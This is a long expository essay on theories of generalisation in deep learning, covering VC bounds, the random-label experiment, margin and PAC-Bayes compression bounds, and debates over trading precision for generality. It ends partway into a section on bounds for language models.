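# Precision and generality in theories of deep-learning generalisation

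## What a theory of generalisation has to predict

Generalisation is a trained model's performance on data not used in its training. A program that correctly labels every photograph in its training set is of little use if it mislabels new ones. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current image and language systems, often have more adjustable numbers than training examples. Many can memorise their training data, yet they usually do well on new data too. A theory of generalisation is meant to explain why, and to predict how well a given network will do.

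### Risk and the generalisation gap

A standard example is the image collection CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 small colour photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "dog" or "airplane". Researchers train a network on 50,000 of them, the training data, and hold back the other 10,000. The network is a function that takes in pixels and outputs a label, and it has many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from random weights. Each step uses a few images and changes the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the mistakes on those images. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. Before training, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, which include the number of layers (depth), the number of units in each layer (width) and the size of each change (learning rate).

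The usual theory assumes that every image, old or new, comes independently from one fixed distribution of images and labels. The risk of a network h is its probability of error on a fresh draw (x, y) from that distribution:

R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

The training error is the share of the training images that the network gets wrong, and the generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error. Researchers can compute the training error but not the exact risk, because they don't know the distribution.

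Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the Inception image network on CIFAR-10. The network had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for every training image. It correctly labelled all the training images and 89.05% of the held-out ones, so its training error was zero and its risk and generalisation gap were both about 11%.

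A network of this size is overparameterised, meaning that many settings of its weights fit the training data perfectly, and some of those would fail badly on new images. Training returns just one of the settings that fit. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to select some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Much of the dispute about generalisation in deep learning concerns what that bias is and how much of it a theory must describe.

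### What a test set settles

The 10,000 held-out images form a test set, and they pin down the risk very well. Provided that somebody fixed the network before looking at them, each test image is like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n such tosses can stray from the true probability. In the form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives it,

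P(|test error − risk| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With n = 10,000 and a 5% chance of failure, ε is 0.0136, so the risk of the Inception network lies between about 9.6% and 12.3% at 95% confidence. At low error rates, a sharper inequality gives a tighter bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The networks' test errors were between 1.3% and 1.8%, and the upper limit on the risk, computed from 10,000 test images, was only half a percentage point higher.

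The calculation requires no knowledge of the network, which is its great strength. But the result applies only to one trained network and one distribution. If an engineer doubles the network's width or halves the training data, the old result can't be used to predict the new network's performance, so the engineer has to train and test again. The result also doesn't carry over to photographs from a different source. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists poor transfer to the real world among the standing complaints against benchmarks.

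The requirement to fix the network first also matters. Suppose a team compares 1,000 networks on the same test images and keeps the best. The guarantee must hold for all 1,000 at once, so the chances of failure add up, but the margin widens only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Classical learning theory extends the same reasoning to every network that training could have produced.

### Bounds that count possibilities

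A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the risk or the gap that holds with high probability over the draw of the data. It would be convenient to apply Hoeffding's inequality to the training error directly and do without a test set. This fails because training picked the network for its success on those very images, so the images are no longer a fair sample of its mistakes. The classical way round is to prove a limit for all the candidates together. For a finite set of N candidates and n training images, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives

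gap ≤ √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With N = 1 this is the test-set calculation again. A computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can represent at most 2 to the power 32,000,000 different networks with a million weights. Put that number in for N, with 50,000 images, and the limit on the gap comes out near 15. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the result is worthless. A bound is vacuous when it is no better than what random guessing would guarantee, and this one is vacuous by a wide margin.

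Counting networks is wasteful, because many of them give the same labels to the same images. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed counting labellings instead. A family of classifiers with two labels, such as "animal" and "vehicle", shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some member produces that labelling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points in a triangle but cannot shatter any four points, so their VC dimension is three. If the four points are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

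Above that size, the number of achievable labellings grows only polynomially with the number of points, while the number of conceivable labellings doubles with each added point. If a family fits a large sample despite this restriction, the fit probably reflects a real pattern. The VC dimension measures flexibility, which need not match the number of parameters. Zhao gives the example of a sine wave with one adjustable frequency, whose VC dimension is infinite because a high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably chosen points. For networks built from rectified linear units, the most common kind, the VC dimension does depend on size. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) showed that the largest VC dimension attainable with W weights in L layers grows roughly as W × L × log W.

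The resulting bound on the gap, with the explicit constants in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), is

gap ≤ √( (d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

for VC dimension d and n training examples. With d and n both equal to 50,000 the right-hand side is about 1.3, already vacuous. A network with a million parameters is worse off, since its VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of parameters. If d is exactly a million, the formula needs about 2.7 million images before it drops below 1, and some 840 million before it guarantees a gap under ten percentage points.

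One of Dziugaite and Roy's digit classifiers shows how far this theory is from practice. It had 943,000 parameters, was trained on 55,000 images and had a test error of 1.8%, yet the best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 56 million. Test error also did not rise with capacity across their experiments, contrary to the theory. The upper limits ranged from 26 million to 187 million, and the largest network had a test error of 1.5%.

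*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that the VC bound is already optimal, up to a constant factor, among bounds that use neither the data nor the training algorithm. Any useful bound for overparameterised networks therefore has to use at least one of them.

### The random-label experiment

The experiment of Zhang and colleagues ruled out the simple version of one defence of capacity-based theories. According to that defence, the true capacity of a network in use might be much smaller than its VC dimension, because gradient descent on real photographs might reach only a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express.

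Zhang et al. (2017) replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 image dataset with one drawn at random, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained the same architectures with the same hyperparameters as for the true labels. No rule connects random labels to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. A small Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training data but scored 9.78% on held-out images, which is about chance for ten classes. Trained on the true labels, also without explicit regularisation, it scored 85.75%. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

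Networks also fitted training sets in which random noise replaced the pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels increased. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

A short theorem in the same paper makes the result less surprising. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any labels to n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to turn each input into a single number, then sorts these numbers and places a threshold just below each. Each of the n hidden units is active only above its own threshold, so the n output weights can be solved for one at a time, starting with the lowest input. Since a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072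 numbers, a million weights are enough to memorise arbitrary labels for about 498,000 such images, about ten times the training set. The theorem proves only that such weights exist, so the experiment was needed to show that ordinary training finds them.

The generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. The architecture, number of parameters, VC dimension and optimiser were the same in both runs, so neither capacity nor the optimiser can explain the difference. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, and holds for every distribution, must also hold for random labels, so it can never be much below 90 points for this network.

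The same experiment shows that two measures related to the VC dimension also fail to explain generalisation. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can match random labels on a given sample. The networks in the experiment match them almost perfectly, so the resulting bound is trivial. Uniform stability measures how much a trained model can change when one training example is replaced. It is a worst-case property of the algorithm and does not depend on whether the labels make sense. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a later republication of the paper, turns the experiment into a general test that rejects any proposed measure of generalisation whose values on natural and randomised data agree.

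Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate restraints on fitting, was the other conventional explanation. It helps, but it explains little of how well networks generalise. Random image cropping and a penalty on large weights together raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

That leaves the inductive bias of training, which is known exactly for linear models. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the solution whose weights have the smallest norm (overall size) among all those that fit the data. But even in linear models, the norm is a poor guide to the risk. On a handwritten-digit task, a preprocessing step cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the solution's norm from about 220 to 390.

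The experiment does not rule out any explanation that depends on the labels, the learned weights or the course of training. Zhao, writing almost ten years later, also takes it to show that the architecture alone does not explain why networks generalise.

### Tight theories and loose theories

The test set and the VC bound are at opposite extremes of precision and generality. The test set gives the risk to within 1.4 percentage points, but only for a single network on a single distribution. The VC bound applies to every distribution and training method, but gives no information about the risk of the networks people use. We can call a theory tight if its predictions are precise and depend on many details of the setting, and loose if it uses few details and holds across many settings but is less precise.

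The tightness of a theory is different from the tightness of a bound. A bound is numerically tight when it is close to the true risk, and a loose theory can give such a bound. For straight lines in the plane with a million training points, the VC formula limits the generalisation gap to about 0.7 percentage points, although it uses nothing about the data except their number. The same theory gives useless bounds for large networks. Conversely, a formula that predicted the risk of one architecture on one dataset to the nearest tenth of a percentage point would be a tight theory even if nobody had proved a bound.

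A theory can also usefully predict things other than the value of the risk. Someone designing a network often wants to know which of two candidates will have the larger gap, or whether more depth will help, and a theory might answer such questions reliably even if its absolute numbers are well off. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, concluded that a satisfactory theory must lie between the two extremes. Others have aimed for numerically tight bounds, or for precise predictions of average behaviour. They differ on how much a theory may use of the data, the architecture and the training run before it is little more than a test set, and on how much precision it can give up and still be useful.

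## The case for giving up some precision

Most research on generalisation bounds tries to bring the bounds closer to the true risk. In 2020 Dziugaite and colleagues proposed also judging a theory by how little information about a network and its data it needs to make predictions. They consider some loss of precision acceptable if the theory needs less information. Their argument has several premises, and it is possible to accept some and reject the rest.

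### From predictions to a middle position

The case for giving up some precision starts from the idea that researchers should judge a theory of generalisation by its predictions. On this view, any systematic rule for predicting generalisation counts as a theory, whether a mathematician derived it or a computer fitted it to past experiments. Researchers should therefore apply the same test to proved bounds and rough formulas, and give a bound no extra credit for its proof if its value rises when the risk falls.

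Theories of generalisation can be compared by how well they cover a family of environments. An environment is one experimental setting, made up of a data distribution, an architecture, a training-set size, a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters. Anyone who proposes a theory has to say which family it should cover. Within that family, a strong theory reaches the desired precision while depending as little as possible on the details of each environment. This standard does not fix the desired precision, which might mean predicting the risk to within two percentage points or only predicting correctly whether an extra layer will widen the generalisation gap.

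The paper then applies this standard to the two extremes. VC theory gives vacuous bounds for real networks, and better constants would not fix the theory, because it often wrongly predicts that a wider or deeper network will have a larger generalisation gap. The usual defences of loose bounds, that nobody has tried to optimise the constants or that a bound is meant to reveal qualitative patterns, don't help when a bound gets the pattern backwards. The paper points to published bounds that grow with the amount of training data while the actual gap shrinks.

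The test set has the opposite fault. It gives a precise estimate of the risk, but only for one network and one distribution, so the paper calls it "essentially silent" as a theory.

The paper concludes from the two failures that any satisfactory theory must lie between the extremes. It must use some property of the data or the learning algorithm, but also "trade precision to decrease our dependence on irrelevant details".

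### Comparing theories by what they use

To make "depending on fewer details" exact, Dziugaite and colleagues imagine a complete record of each experiment. The record holds the hyperparameters, the random seed, the training and held-out data, the weights at every step of training, and anything else that one could compute from these. A generalisation measure C depends only on the variables V₁, …, Vₖ if some function g gives its value from them alone:

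C = g(V₁, …, Vₖ)

On this view, if two measures are about equally precise and one needs only some of the other's variables, the one that needs fewer is better. For example, an engineer can use a measure computed from the architecture and the number of training examples to choose between designs before training any of them. A measure that also needs the learned weights is available only after training, so it would have to be more precise to be worth having.

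The rule can't rank two measures when neither measure's variables include all of the other's, as when one uses the number of layers and the other uses the training images. The paper's NeurIPS area chair raised a related worry about the bounds that Dziugaite and colleagues compared. These bounds use different amounts of information and computation, and some limit the error of a single network while others limit an average over many, so a single ranking of them needs careful reading.

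More seriously, the result depends on which variables are on the list. The complete record includes every derived quantity, including the generalisation gap itself. A "measure" that simply returns the recorded gap uses a single variable and is always right. This is obviously not meant to count as a theory, but the subset rule does not exclude it. Somebody first has to decide which variables are basic inputs and which are results.

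*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the same problem in attempts to call one classifier simpler than another. The length of a classifier's description depends on the language used, so a description that is short in one language can be long in another. Counting parameters does not avoid this, because choosing the parameters is also choosing a language. The subset rule has the same weakness, since it works well when everyone agrees on a list such as architecture, training data and learned weights, but cannot settle a dispute about the list.

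### Three bounds for one classifier

The authors' main example is the support vector machine, a linear classifier much older than deep learning. Each input x is a list of p numbers and each label y is +1 or −1. The classifier has a weight vector w, also of p numbers, and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Its decision boundary is a flat surface through the origin. Suppose that some such surface separates the two classes perfectly. Usually many surfaces then separate the training data, and the support vector machine chooses by the rule

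minimise ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example i

where ‖w‖ is the length, or norm, of w. The distance from an input to the boundary is |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w‖. A shorter w that still meets the constraint therefore leaves more room between the boundary and the nearest training example. This room is called the margin, and the rule picks the boundary with the widest one.

Suppose there are n = 10,000 training examples in p = 1,000,000 dimensions, and every input lies within distance ρ of the origin. Suppose also that an ideal weight vector w* satisfies y⟨w*, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every example (x, y) the distribution can produce, and that ρ‖w*‖ = 10. Every input is then at least ρ/10 from the ideal boundary.

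One explanation of why the classifier generalises uses only the dimension. These classifiers have VC dimension p, and any of them that fits the training data has a risk of at most order p/n, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound has no square root, unlike the general VC bound, because the training error is zero. A classifier with a risk of 1% has a chance of only about e⁻¹⁰⁰ of labelling 10,000 fresh examples without a mistake, so bad classifiers rarely fit the training data. For p = 50 and n = 10,000 the rate is 0.5%, which is enough to explain the good performance without using any property of the support vector machine except that it fits the data. For a million dimensions the rate is 100, which is useless as a bound because a probability is never more than 1.

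Now suppose that a researcher keeps adding features to a text classifier, first one for every word and then one for every pair of words, and that it goes on working equally well. The dimension-based theory has no explanation for this. A theory based on the margin might, since it limits the risk to the order of

(ρ‖w*‖)² / n

which is 1% here. The number of dimensions does not appear.

The perceptron, a still older algorithm, shows why the dimension can drop out. It starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time. Whenever it mislabels an example (x, y), it adds yx to w. Let u be the direction of w* and let γ = 1/‖w*‖ be the ideal margin. Every mistake increases ⟨w, u⟩ by at least γ. It also increases ‖w‖² by at most ρ², because on a mistake w and yx never point in similar directions. After k mistakes, therefore,

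kγ ≤ ⟨w, u⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ ρ√k

and so k ≤ (ρ/γ)² = (ρ‖w*‖)² = 100. On a stream of 10,000 fresh examples the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, or 1%, whether the inputs have fifty dimensions or a million.

Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved that the support vector machine itself achieves this rate with high probability. Earlier high-probability bounds had an extra logarithmic factor, and whether it could be removed had been an open question since Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work in the 1970s. The rate is also the best possible in general, because no learning algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below the order of min{p, (ρ‖w*‖)²}/n. If a few training examples lie on the wrong side, the same quantity goes under a square root, so 1% becomes 10%.

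Dziugaite and colleagues print the margin bound without the square, as ρ‖w*‖/n. That would give 0.1% here, but the lower limit of Hanneke and Kontorovich rules it out as a general rate. The slip does not damage the argument, but it changes the value of p above which the margin gives the smaller limit. That value is 100 with the square and would be 10 without it.

All these rates omit constant factors, so the 1% is not a guarantee. A standard proof with explicit constants gives a limit of 2ρ‖w*‖/√n + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), where δ is the chance of failure. At 95% confidence this comes to about 23%, which is still useful compared with the 50% error of random guessing. This limit also holds in any number of dimensions.

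The third bound uses the norm of the learned weights, which I will write as w_S, in place of the unknown w*.

 

We can compute ‖w_S‖ from a training set, but not ‖w*‖. Since w* meets the constraint on every training example and w_S is the shortest vector that does, ‖w_S‖ can't exceed ‖w*‖. If ρ‖w_S‖ = 8, the rate is 64/10,000, or 0.64%. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that bounds of this kind are really about a class of classifiers rather than the individual one. The learned norm determines the class, and the proof covers every weight vector up to that length.

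This bound depends, oddly, on the scale of the learned weights. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ the same for every input, so the classifier's labels and risk are unchanged. But ρ‖w‖ is now 80, and the formula gives 64%. Dividing the weights by ten instead gives 0.0064%, which is not a valid limit because the smaller weights break the constraint yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 on which the proof relies.

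The norm of the weight vector predicts the risk only because of how it arose. When the classes lie close together, the training rule has to return a long weight vector, and the data are also harder to classify. Changing the norm directly would make it an unreliable predictor, just as moving a barometer's needle by hand would make it unreliable for forecasting storms.

### Limited scope

Dziugaite and colleagues conclude from the example that several explanations can be right at once, each for a different family of environments. When the data has fifty dimensions and a wide margin, either the dimension or the margin can explain the classifier's success. Only the margin still explains it if the family includes embeddings of ever higher dimension, and only the dimension does if the family includes data with almost no margin. It therefore makes little sense to ask which is the real explanation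 without specifying the family.

They also conclude that a useful theory must have a limited scope. A theory that had to hold under every conceivable intervention, including rescaling the weights after training, could rely only on quantities that cause the gap, which would exclude the learned norm. Yet the learned norm requires only the training data, and it works as long as the weights are not changed after training. Requiring measures to be causal would exclude some that predict well in practice. They would keep such measures and look for the interventions that make them fail, because they think knowing where a theory fails can lead to a more general one.

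Any theory can be defended by limiting its scope. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd theory, which relates double descent and grokking to the number of a network's parameters that are prime. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. In grokking, a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted the training data. The number of prime parameters tracks both effects, but a formula fitted to the observations afterwards is unlikely to help with anything else. The paper recommends using such surprising phenomena to refine broad theories, such as the classical account of overfitting.

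The two positions are closer than they look. A limited scope does no harm if the theorist states it before the test. If the theorist limits the scope afterwards to the cases that worked, the prime-number theory also passes.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are less comfortable with local theories. Classical learning theory supports the general rule that a simple class of models makes a small gap likely, and the rule needs no assumption about the subject matter. Recent explanations of deep learning instead assume that a certain kind of function suits the data, which is true only in some domains. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite evidence that standard networks' preference for simple functions is close to ideal for classifying images but a poor fit for data in tables. They see this as a retreat to a "piecemeal investigation of what inductive biases hold in what domains". It is a retreat if the aim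 was a general theory of induction, but someone who wants to know why networks do well on photographs seems to lose little by it.

### Who decides which details are irrelevant

When a theory gives up precision to depend less on "irrelevant details", those details must matter a little, or only in some settings, because leaving out a strictly irrelevant detail would lose no precision. For example, two networks that differ only in their random seed usually differ slightly in risk. Few people would mind that a theory that omits the seed cannot predict this difference.

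The support vector machine example shows how much precision a theory loses by omitting the dimension p. With a million dimensions, the margin rate of 1% is already the best possible up to a constant, so leaving p out of the formula loses nothing more than that constant. With p = 50 the best rate is 0.5%, so a theory that uses only the margin is off by a factor of two. With p = 10 it is off by a factor of ten. Whether the dimension is an irrelevant detail therefore depends on which values of p the theory should cover and how large an error its users will tolerate. Both are choices, and the paper's definition of a strong theory requires them to be made in advance.

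The question then is which family of environments to choose. A reviewer of Dziugaite and colleagues' paper objected that the results depend on how finely the environments were divided, and would probably look quite different if only two network widths had been tried. This is true, but it applies to any test of a theory with a stated scope, because changing the family changes the claim being tested. The objection has more force against anyone who treats a result for one family as an assessment of the theory in general.

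Researchers disagree about how much precision to give up for generality. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), for example, rejects explanations tied too closely to one type of network unit or to classification tasks.

Evidence bears on some of the disagreement. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that facts about the world determine which features of the data matter. Classical theory allows for any distribution, including ones that are hopeless to learn from, but photographs have a particular structure. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar within an object and to change abruptly at its edge, and this pattern looks much the same at different scales. Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek found that, in photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, the strength of the contrast falls with spatial frequency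 according to a power law. If networks succeed on images because they exploit such regularities, then a theory of image classification that omits them leaves out something relevant, whatever kind of theory the theorist prefers.

Batterman and Woodward also examined handwritten digits, and found that correlations among three pixels distinguish sevens from fours better than correlations between two. This shows that the images contain the information, but it is weaker evidence that networks use it. The more direct test is to change one detail, hold the others fixed and see whether the gap changes. The random-label experiment was such a test, and its result means that any theory of these networks must include the relation between images and labels.

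### Whether two failures imply a middle

The objections to VC theory and the test set, even if they are all correct, show only that a satisfactory theory is neither of them. It would have to lie between them only if all theories fell on a single line from precision to generality. The support vector machine is a counterexample. At a million dimensions, the margin-based theory is far more precise than the dimension-based one. It is also more general in the embeddings it covers, though less general in the data, which must have a wide margin.

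The argument assumes that a theory has to be less precise than a test set, and that some theory between the two extremes is satisfactory. Mathematics and experiments may settle whether these assumptions hold, but the failures of the two extremes don't establish either one. A formula might predict the risk to within a percentage point from a handful of statistics, with almost no loss of precision. Or the details that matter could differ so much from one setting to the next that no theory in the middle is satisfactory.

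The treatment of the test set is also open to question. A test error describes only one network, but testing as a procedure is extremely general, since it is equally accurate for any architecture and any distribution. Few theories could match its precision across a whole family of environments. The only ground for excluding it is that it requires the finished network and a supply of new labelled data. The case for giving up some precision therefore rests mainly on the standard of using fewer details, which is the part of the case that depends on an agreed list of variables.

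The standard is more persuasive for some questions than for others. A hospital deciding whether to use a finished network on its own patients needs an accurate number for that network, and has no reason to prefer a theory that uses less information. An engineer who has a hundred designs and can afford to train only three must choose before any test results exist. A rough prediction from the architecture and the size of the dataset is more useful for that choice than an exact measurement made after the money is spent.

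## The case for numerically tight bounds

Suppose a proved bound, computed from the training data alone, limits a network's risk to 3%, and the true risk is 2%. A hospital that wants to use the network then has a guarantee without setting aside any labelled patient data for testing. The bound also helps researchers explain the network's success, because every term in it is measured, and the facts behind those measurements are enough to account for most of that success. A proved bound that is close to the true risk, with all its assumptions met, is much less likely to be right for the wrong reason than a theory that predicts only which of two networks will do better.

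### A guarantee from a file size

The simplest bound of this kind depends on how briefly one can describe the network that training found. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a short proof. For a single network h fixed in advance, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is

P(risk − training error ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

The classical bound for N candidates divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among them, but the shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, give each possible network h a weight P(h), so that all the weights add up to at most 1, and allow h a chance of failure of P(h)δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives

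t = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The separate chances of failure add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the limit holds for every network at once, including the one that training selects.

A scheme for storing networks as files supplies the weights. If no file is the beginning of another, and h takes up C bits, then the weights P(h) = 2^(−C) add up to at most 1, and

gap ≤ √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

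An ordinary file does not mark its own end, but recording its length costs only about 27 extra bits for a file of 10,000.

With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a description of 10,000 bits limits the gap to 0.26. A description of a million bits gives a limit of 2.6, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. The limit passes 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. To guarantee a gap below ten percentage points, the description can be at most about 180 bytes. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, and a network with a million weights can have a short description if a short rule generates them all.

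The bound is also vacuous for random labels, as it should be. Recording 50,000 random labels with ten possible values takes about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all encodes them, so for almost every random labelling its description must be about that long, and the formula then gives 1.07. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) prove this in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They also compressed CIFAR-10's true labels from 20.3 kilobytes to 8.6, counting both their best network and the information needed to correct its mistakes.

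The result depends on the storage scheme, just as any measure of simplicity depends on a language. Wilson replies that a program for translating between two languages takes up kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. It is not negligible for CIFAR-10, where one extra kilobyte raises the bound for a 10,000-bit network from 26 to 36 percentage points. The bound is valid for any scheme chosen before seeing the data, but it is tight only if the scheme is chosen well.

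### The PAC-Bayes bound

Describing one exact network wastes bits if many similar networks would do equally well. A PAC-Bayes bound avoids this by applying to a randomised predictor, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q each time it labels an input. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state, with probability at least 1 − δ,

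average risk under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Here P is the prior, a distribution over networks that the researcher fixes before seeing the data. Q is the posterior, which the researcher may choose in any way after seeing the data. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, in which case the predictor has learned nothing from the data, and it grows as Q concentrates on networks that are unlikely under P. The last term accounts for the confidence level. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence it is about 9, while the divergence for a trained network is often in the thousands.

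If P spreads a single weight evenly over an interval and Q spreads it evenly over one eighth of that interval, the divergence is ln 8, or three bits. Storing the weight exactly might take 32 bits. A network that still works when its weights are only roughly right therefore has a small penalty. Widening Q reduces the penalty further but eventually raises the training error, so the best bound balances the two.

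If Q puts all its probability on one network h, the divergence becomes ln(1/P(h)) and the PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the description-length bound, apart from small terms. Wilson therefore rejects the common complaint that PAC-Bayes theory covers only randomised networks.

### From digits to photographs

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network in 2017. They trained a network as usual, then searched for a distribution around its weights that minimised the bound. On their digit task, the bound was 16.1%, far above the normally trained networks' test errors of under 2% but well below the 50% error of random guessing.

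Tight bounds were harder to get on larger problems. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compressed networks to get an error bound of 96.5% on ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 categories gives an error of 99.9%. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight".

Lotfi and colleagues found much shorter descriptions by restricting training. They start from random weights θ₀ and allow only changes of the form

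θ = θ₀ + Aw

where A is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. Since the random seed for θ₀ and A is fixed in advance, only w needs storing. For CIFAR-10, w had 3,500 entries, each rounded to one of seven values. That takes at most 3,500 × log₂ 7, or about 9,800 bits. Trying several settings and keeping the best also has a price, but a small one, since a choice among eight combinations adds three bits. The resulting bound on the risk was 58.2%. The best earlier bound with a prior fixed in advance was about 90%, the same as guessing.

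They also computed bounds with priors trained on part of the data:

| Dataset | Prior fixed before any data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the right-hand column are much tighter, but their priors depend on the data. For CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 images, centred the prior on it, and computed the bound from the other 10,000. They got the best bound by leaving the network unchanged. The divergence was then almost zero, so the bound was essentially Hoeffding's inequality applied to 10,000 held-back images, which is the test-set calculation. They drew this conclusion themselves and argued that only the left-hand column helps to explain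 generalisation. Wilson, one of the group, nevertheless cites the 16.6% as a sign of how tight such bounds can be. That figure is a valid guarantee, but description length contributed almost nothing to it.

The bounds with fixed priors are weaker, but they change in sensible ways when the data, architecture or starting weights change. Shuffling the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image made convolutional networks, which rely on neighbouring pixels, harder to compress and worsened their bounds. Shuffling the labels pushed every bound to 100%. On rotated digits, a network built to treat rotated images alike had a better bound than an ordinary network of the same size, but it lost this advantage on upright digits. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet cut the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%.

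The bounds also suggest that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent is not essential to whatever makes these networks compressible, although a popular explanation of generalisation is that this randomness steers training towards good solutions. Training on all the data at every step, which removes the randomness, gave a bound of 11.2% on MNIST, against 11.6% for the stochastic method. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, the bounds were 75.3% without the randomness and 74.7% with it.

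### Wilson's claim that the explanation already exists

Wilson argues that the theory needed to explain deep learning has existed for decades, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The random-label experiment looked paradoxical because VC dimension and Rademacher complexity measure what a whole family of networks can fit, whereas description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the particular network that training produces. A family's flexibility does not harm generalisation if the learner also favours simple networks, a preference Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

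Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, so that high-degree terms are used only when they are needed to fit the data. The polynomial fits simple curves sensibly, yet it can also fit pure noise. This combination seemed strange in neural networks, although nobody finds the polynomial mysterious.

Wilson argues that larger neural networks have a stronger bias towards simplicity. Among the weight settings that fit the data, those with short descriptions take up a larger share as the network grows. One piece of evidence is that repeatedly drawing random weights until a set fits the training data can produce networks that generalise about as well as trained ones.

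Wilson says one can evaluate the bound by training a network, recording its training error, measuring the size of the stored file and putting both numbers into the formula. Taken literally, this procedure gives a useless bound for the networks that started the debate. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had 1.65 million weights, or about 53 million bits at 32 bits each, and the formula gives a limit near 19, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The raw file is also the same size whether the labels are true or random. The bound separates the two cases only if someone finds a compression scheme that exploits the difference, and the quality of the explanation depends on that scheme.

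Larger networks usually generalise better, but the 2022 bounds were best for a network with slightly more weights than training images and got worse for larger ones. Lotfi and colleagues listed this as a limitation. Wilson nevertheless cites the 2022 paper and later work on language models to support the claim that bounds can improve with size. In one of the 2022 paper's experiments, the bound did get worse and then better again as the network widened.

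### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on the actual next token is −log₂ p bits. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality, which requires one, cannot be applied directly. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses the standard remedy of mixing the model's prediction with a small share α of a uniform guess over all V tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α) bits. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.01, this limit is about 22 bits, and the square-root penalty is multiplied by roughly that amount.

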